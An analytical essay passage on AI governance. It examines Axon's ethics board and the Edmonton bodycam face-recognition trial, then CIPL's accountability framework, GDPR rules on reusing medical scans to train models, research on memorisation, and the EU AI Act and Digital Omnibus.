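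The Edmonton Police Commission, a civilian body, also oversaw the police. Its chair, Ben Henderson, said the commission looked at the project in September 2025 and had no objections, in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Axon had declined to name the supplier of the face recognition model, which was revealed only in April 2026 to be Corsight AI. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily stopped using Corsight's technology after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias. A "critical fault" had also stopped the Edmonton system from matching faces for a week.

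The police had announced that the commission and a committee under the police chief would review the results before deciding on more tests in 2026, according to the Municipal Information Network (2025). Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Henderson still expected a police report before any further action, and McLeod was still reviewing the project. That month Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the project probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab, *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*, 2026). The R Street Institute's November 2026 account describes the trial but gives no results.

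### What a board without a veto can do

Axon's first board met most of CIPL's conditions. Its members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials from outside the company, and its operating principles required Axon to consult it. In 2022 it lacked management support, which CIPL lists as something to ensure. But management decides whether to give that support and can withdraw it whenever the board becomes inconvenient.

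A board like this can persuade a company that is undecided. It learns about products before the public does, and if it is allowed to publish its views, it can warn lawmakers and customers. Its members can also resign, which does some harm to the company's reputation, but they then lose their access. The board can't bind the company to an earlier decision, so after the resignations Axon was free to decide for itself that face recognition had become accurate enough to test.

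A veto would help, but a company that grants one can usually take it back. A more modest change would be to require the company to publish the board's advice before a launch. Axon could still have announced its drones, but schools and police forces would have learned at the same moment that the board had rejected even a narrow pilot.

### Self-regulation and paperwork

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington and one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that ethics is good but that "law needs to be a backstop", because society uses law to decide what it forbids and requires. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project who worked with the board, found it "very problematic" to rely on companies to set up boards that address the harms of their own products. Their criticism applies to much of the Wheel. A company can look careful in its records by appointing a responsible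 AI officer, adopting a code and filling in assessments, without ever dropping a profitable product.

CIPL answers that accountability, as it uses the term, adds to the law and does not replace it. It warned in 2020 that human involvement must go beyond "compliance checkboxing" and that redress must not become a rubber stamp. *Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024) traces the idea of accountability to American laws such as the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, on bribery abroad, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, on company accounts. Those laws are not self-regulation, because they require companies to keep internal controls.

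The comparison also shows that the Wheel has weaker outside enforcement. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, outside auditors must check the controls of larger listed companies, and executives can go to prison for certifying false accounts. Under the GDPR, a regulator can at least demand a company's impact assessment and fine the company, but no regulator has such powers over a voluntary ethics board. CIPL's answer is therefore fairly good for impact assessments, if they reach the regulator in time, and poor for review boards.

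### CIPL's later evidence

CIPL tried to provide stronger evidence in its 2024 study. It chose 20 organisations that it considered committed to responsible AI, interviewed each of them, read public documents and ones the organisations supplied, and sorted their practices under the seven elements. It named 18 of the organisations, including Google, IBM, Accenture, Microsoft and Mastercard. This clearly improves on the anonymous list of 2020, because readers know who most of the participants were and how CIPL gathered the material.

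The organisations told CIPL that trust in AI was a business priority and that support from senior leaders was crucial. They welcomed guidance from regulators and wanted common definitions of AI terms. Some of this is useful to a company starting a programme. One of the study's stated aims was to show that accountability frameworks are "demonstrable, enforceable, and effective", but it can't show that they are effective because CIPL picked organisations it already thought well of, had no comparison group, and relied on what the organisations said or wrote about themselves. In its headline finding on risk, CIPL calls a risk-based approach "the most effective", but in the text beneath it reports only that organisations believe this.

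Dun & Bradstreet also took part in the study. The dispute over the €10 phone contract began before the study and concerned only the group's Austrian company, so it doesn't prove that the group's AI programme was bad. But it illustrates what interviews with a company's own staff are likely to miss, because CIPL did not interview the customer who received no proper explanation.

CIPL's *Agentic AI* (2025) covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. CIPL thanks three technology companies, HCLTech, Salesforce and Workday, for their "support" and contributions, and its case studies feature products from all three. According to one, HCLTech's platform speeds up software testing by 35 to 50%. Another describes Workday's contract software as "industry-leading". A third explains that Salesforce's customers can set strict limits on how agents handle personal data,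 but doesn't include the number who do. By contrast, a case study on an agent that helps cancer doctors prepare for meetings includes the caveat that no clinic has used it yet.

Agents also make the Wheel harder to apply. CIPL defines them partly by their ability to adjust their behaviour and learn from experience, and it says many of the most complex risks arise in systems where several agents interact. Such a system may behave differently a few months after a review board approves it, even if nobody has released an update. The company would then rely less on its pre-launch assessment and more on monitoring and its ability to switch the system off.

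## Reusing medical scans to train AI, and what the report asked of regulators

Review boards and monitoring are of little use to a company that can't lawfully get the data to train its model. Often the data already exist in an archive but were collected for a different purpose. CIPL gives the example of old medical scans and charts, in which new computer vision software may find patterns that doctors weren't looking for at the time. It fears that a narrow reading of purpose limitation would stop such research.

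Suppose a hospital has 50,000 chest scans that it took to diagnose patients, and it now wants to use them to train a model that finds lung tumours earlier. Most of the patients would probably welcome such a model, but none of them were scanned for that purpose.

### Five criteria for a new purpose

The GDPR allows an organisation to reuse data for a new purpose unless that purpose is incompatible with the original one. To assess compatibility, the hospital must consider at least the five criteria in Article 6(4), unless the patients have consented or a specific law permits the reuse. The table applies these criteria to the hospital's plan and to an insurer's plan to obtain the scans and train a model that sets premiums.

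| Criterion | Hospital's tumour model | Insurer's pricing model |
|---|---|---|
| Link between old and new purpose | Fairly close, since both serve diagnosis | Weak |
| Context, including the relationship with the patients | Patients trusted this hospital with the scans | Patients had no reason to expect an insurer to get them |
| Nature of the data | Health data, which call for caution | The same |
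| Possible consequences for the patients | Mostly the risk of a leak | A leak, and perhaps higher premiums later |
| Safeguards | The hospital can remove names and keep the scans on its own systems | The insurer can remove names, but the scans leave the hospital |

The GDPR doesn't weight the criteria, so lawyers could disagree about the hospital's case, though it is a decent one. The insurer's case is poor.

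CIPL calls the criteria helpful but proposes a looser test. It would allow any further use that is consistent with the original purpose, can coexist with it and does not undermine or negate it. The insurer comes close to passing, because setting premiums doesn't undermine a diagnosis from ten years ago. The main obstacle would be CIPL's added condition that safeguards must prevent "unwarranted increased risks". CIPL openly suggests that regulators rely less on the original terms of collection and more on the impact of the new use.

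CIPL goes further on training, asking regulators to treat it as a separate purpose and to deem it compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. The insurer could then train its model without showing any link between diagnosis and premiums. CIPL warns that "use for AI" is too vague a purpose to tell people anything useful, but "training an algorithm" is hardly clearer. A footnote in the report offers a narrower route, treating training as research. Under the GDPR, scientific research already counts as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards, and the hospital's training fits the description of scientific research much better than the insurer's does.

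### A legal basis for health data

Reusing health data requires more than a compatible purpose. CIPL suggests that companies could train models on the basis of legitimate interest. This allows an organisation to use data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate aim and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim. A private hospital can use this basis, which is unavailable to public hospitals for their public tasks, but it also needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, which otherwise prohibits the use of health data.

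Legitimate interest is not among the exceptions in Article 9. The hospital could ask each patient for explicit consent, which is hard to get from people it last saw in 2012, or look for an EU or national law that permits this kind of research. CIPL's discussion of the scans doesn't address this problem, although the report elsewhere mentions Article 9 as an obstacle to testing for bias.

In *Ten Recommendations for Global AI Regulation* (2023), CIPL wrote that data protection laws may not offer enough legal bases for developers to use health and other sensitive data to prevent biased results. In 2020, it had concluded that most of these laws were flexible enough.

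### How many scans are necessary?

CIPL argues that data minimization means using only the data necessary for the purpose, which can still mean a lot of data. This is a fair reading of the GDPR. A model trained on 200 scans may miss rare tumours, so the hospital can justify using thousands. It also needs the eventual diagnoses, but not names or addresses. It probably needs each patient's age and sex to check whether the model works equally well for everyone.

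Under CIPL's proposal, a company would demonstrate data minimization by documenting why it needs the data and what it expects to learn, even for data that is "not on its face strictly necessary". This is weak evidence of necessity because the document proves only that the company has a reason for using the data, though it gives a regulator something to question.

The hospital could instead test how many scans it needs by training the model on 10,000, then on 20,000, and continuing until more scans no longer improved accuracy on a separate test set. If accuracy levelled off at 30,000, the hospital would have no good reason to use the other 20,000. Companies told CIPL that they sometimes used smaller data sets of higher quality.

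### Does training harm anyone?

CIPL wants regulators to be more flexible about training than about deployment. It reasons that nobody makes decisions about individuals during training, so the risk of harm from reusing their data is "lessened or eliminated entirely". The risk is often lower, since a patient whose scan helps to train a tumour model doesn't lose any treatment because of it. But some risk can remain, because the hospital may have made another copy of the scan, which a thief could steal, and the model may have memorised the scan.

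Dar and colleagues tested this with medical images in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025). They trained image generators on several sets of patient data and used a separate AI system to detect copies in the output. About 37% of the patient data was copied, and about 69% of the generated images were copies of patient data. Larger data sets, smaller models and varying the training images reduced copying, while training for too long increased it.

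These models produced images, whereas a tumour detector produces a score or a label. It can't simply display a patient's scan, and the percentages don't apply to it. A copied scan also has no name attached, though someone with another copy might be able to identify the patient. The study refutes "eliminated entirely" as a general claim about training, but given these limits, it doesn't show that the hospital's plan is dangerous.

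The study also matters for synthetic data, one of CIPL's technical aids, which a computer generates to replace real records. If the generator has memorised real scans, a hospital that shares its synthetic scans could be sharing its patients' real ones. In federated learning, another aid, several hospitals train a model together while each keeps its scans on its own computers. This avoids a large central archive, but the model can still memorise scans. CIPL said in 2020 that such tools were at an early stage and often too expensive for smaller organisations.

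In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board addressed memorisation in its Opinion 28/2024. It advised regulators not to assume that a model is anonymous just because its developer didn't intend it to reveal personal data. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting those data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The Board also accepted that legitimate interest can be a basis for training, after a case-by-case assessment, as CIPL had suggested. But it said unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful too, unless the model is anonymous, which makes it harder to treat training and deployment as separate matters. The opinion did not cover compatible purposes or special categories of data such as health data, leaving two of the hospital's main questions open.

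CIPL had also asked for a "flexible interpretation" of anonymous and pseudonymous data. This may be its most far-reaching request, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. If a regulator wrongly accepts that the scans are anonymous, patients lose all the GDPR's protections for those scans, including the right to object. CIPL itself had earlier observed that data become harder to de-identify effectively as more data become available, which is a reason for caution.

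### Advice to lawmakers, in January and February

CIPL advised lawmakers to keep rules technology-neutral because most of the problems it discusses are older than AI. If a bank's formula unfairly rejects a borrower, it matters little to the borrower whether a machine learned the formula or an employee wrote it. CIPL's 2023 paper adds the example of k-nearest neighbours, a simple algorithm that shops use to recommend products and hospitals use to predict heart attacks. A law that regulated the algorithm itself would treat both uses alike.

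The argument for technology-neutral law is a good one about decisions, but weaker about training. CIPL itself describes the training phase as "novel to AI" and wants regulators to treat it differently, which is hard to reconcile with asking for technology-neutral law. Models that learn from data can also memorise it, a risk that doesn't arise with a formula written by an employee.

In the January 2020 text, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership warned that laws specific to AI risked "creating harms without corresponding benefits". By late February its warning was milder: such regulation "may hamper" innovation and good practice unless it allows responsible companies to experiment, learn and grow. In both versions, the Centre says that AI-specific rules could miss the underlying problem and duplicate existing law, but in the later one it accepts that a tolerable AI law is possible.

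The February version also adds six points for a "layered" approach to regulation:

- Build on existing laws, both general ones and those for particular sectors.
- Set principles and outcomes, and avoid rigid, detailed rules.
- Weigh benefits as well as risks, and take account of reticence risk.
- Have data protection authorities interpret their laws progressively, so that these laws enable AI.
- Encourage and reward accountable companies.
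- Try new forms of supervision, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and hubs where different regulators can resolve conflicts.

The document doesn't explain the changes. CIPL knew an EU law was likely, since it cites European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's promise to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission also published a white paper on AI eight days before the final report. The promise or the white paper could have prompted the softer wording, but so could comments from members or ordinary editing.

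Progressive interpretation is the most demanding of the report's requests to regulators. Part of their job is to interpret old laws sensibly for new technology, but data protection authorities must also enforce the limits that lawmakers chose, even when those limits get in the way of a useful product. If research on old scans needs a new exception, a parliament can debate its conditions in public, which is harder to do with a regulator's guidance.

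### How the advice changed as the AI Act took shape

CIPL answered the Commission's white paper in June 2020 with a submission on how to "leverage" the GDPR. By March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act, CIPL (2021) was advising that an AI law should cover only high-risk uses, include an explicit duty of accountability, give sandboxes a legal basis and treat enforcement as a last resort.

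CIPL also wanted companies to use their own impact assessments to decide whether a system was high-risk. Any official list of high-risk systems would create only a presumption, which a company could rebut. In CIPL's example, software that looks for diabetic eye disease may not be high-risk if it only decides which patients a specialist should see first, but it may well be if it makes the diagnosis and starts treatment without a doctor. The distinction is sensible, but a bad ranking could still leave an urgent patient waiting for weeks, and the company making the assessment would have an interest in rating the risk as low.

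CIPL cited Open Loop, a Facebook programme in which ten AI start-ups tried impact assessments, as evidence that they work. According to CIPL, all ten became better at identifying risks. But the programme was small and had no comparison group, and it doesn't show that a company will call its own product high-risk when doing so brings extra duties.

CIPL also changed one of its risk ratings. In 2020 it cited AI that monitors online platforms for terrorism and child abuse as an example of a use whose benefits might outweigh its high risks. In 2021 it listed software that identifies harmful or illegal content among uses with little or no risk. The earlier rating was more convincing, because a mistaken removal can silence someone and a mistaken accusation of child abuse can do far more harm.

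In October 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, CIPL still argued for technology-neutral rules and against fixed categories of high-risk AI. It again proposed treating training as a separate purpose and repeated its broad view of compatibility, but added the condition that the new use "do not increase the risk of harm". Taken literally, this is stricter than the 2020 version, which ruled out only unwarranted increases. Even another copy of the hospital's scans adds some risk, so it would fail the 2023 condition.

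The EU published the AI Act in July 2024. The Act bans some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency for some others and leaves most of the rest alone. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. As CIPL advised, the Act matches duties to risk and provides for sandboxes. Every member state should have at least one sandbox by August 2027. But the Act is specific to AI, and CIPL originally hoped to avoid such a law. It also lists high-risk uses in an annex. Providers can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but they have much less freedom than CIPL wanted.

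These similarities don't show that CIPL influenced the Act. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had already proposed a risk model with several levels, which CIPL criticised as too complex. Data protection authorities in Britain, France and Norway had sandbox schemes by 2021, and Singapore had one for financial technology.

### Can a company weigh a right against a benefit?

Some critics object to the risk-based approach itself. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats the protection of personal data as a separate right, and requires organisations to process data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legitimate basis in law. On this view, purpose limitation not only prevents harm but also lets patients give a hospital their scans for one reason without having to accept every other use that someone later judges safe. The insurer takes that choice away from them by training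 its model on the scans, even if no patient is harmed.

But the Charter also permits proportionate limits on rights, and several GDPR provisions already require weighing interests and risks, including those on legitimate interest and impact assessments. People have an interest in better diagnosis as well as in control over their data.

The reply is a strong answer to anyone who would rule out all balancing. But CIPL also wants regulators to interpret the legal duties in light of risk, which makes its assurance that companies must still comply fully with the law less reassuring. If purpose limitation comes to mean little more than "do no harm", a company can comply fully with it and still surprise its customers. A reasonable compromise would be for the hospital to tell former patients about the project and let them opt out. This would respect their choice without requiring 50,000 signatures,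 though the hospital would still need a ground under Article 9.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. It has separate parts for the AI Act and data protection. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to the AI part in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

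Most of the AI Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the main ones for high-risk systems. The December 2027 date for hiring tools covers everything on the Act's own list of high-risk uses. For AI in regulated products, probably including a tumour detector sold as a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026.

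European Parliament Research explains that one reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. Because the Act sets fairly general requirements and leaves much of the detail to standards, companies still lacked complete guidance on what to do. The Act's approach is fairly close to the outcome-based law CIPL recommended, although CIPL might see the delay as a warning against detailed rules.

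Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time.

The data protection part is not yet law. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council must negotiate a final text with the Commission. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new Article 88bis in the Council's text that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI without asking for consent. Many developers already do this, but its legality has been disputed.

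The privacy campaign group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, thinks the article goes much further. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), it would automatically presume that a company's interest prevails whenever the company uses data "in the context of AI", even if the data are decades old and the people were never its customers. The Council's text refers to people's existing right to object, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway. If noyb is right about the presumption, the text gives companies more than CIPL asked for in 2020, when CIPL described legitimate interest as a balancing test. Cornelißen's summary mentions no such presumption, so the outcome depends largely on the article's final wording and how courts interpret it.

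The Council was more cautious about anonymous data. The Commission had proposed that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation. The Council's text would also let companies use sensitive data to train AI models under new safeguards. These safeguards may matter more to the hospital than Article 88bis, because legitimate interest alone would still not let it use the scans.
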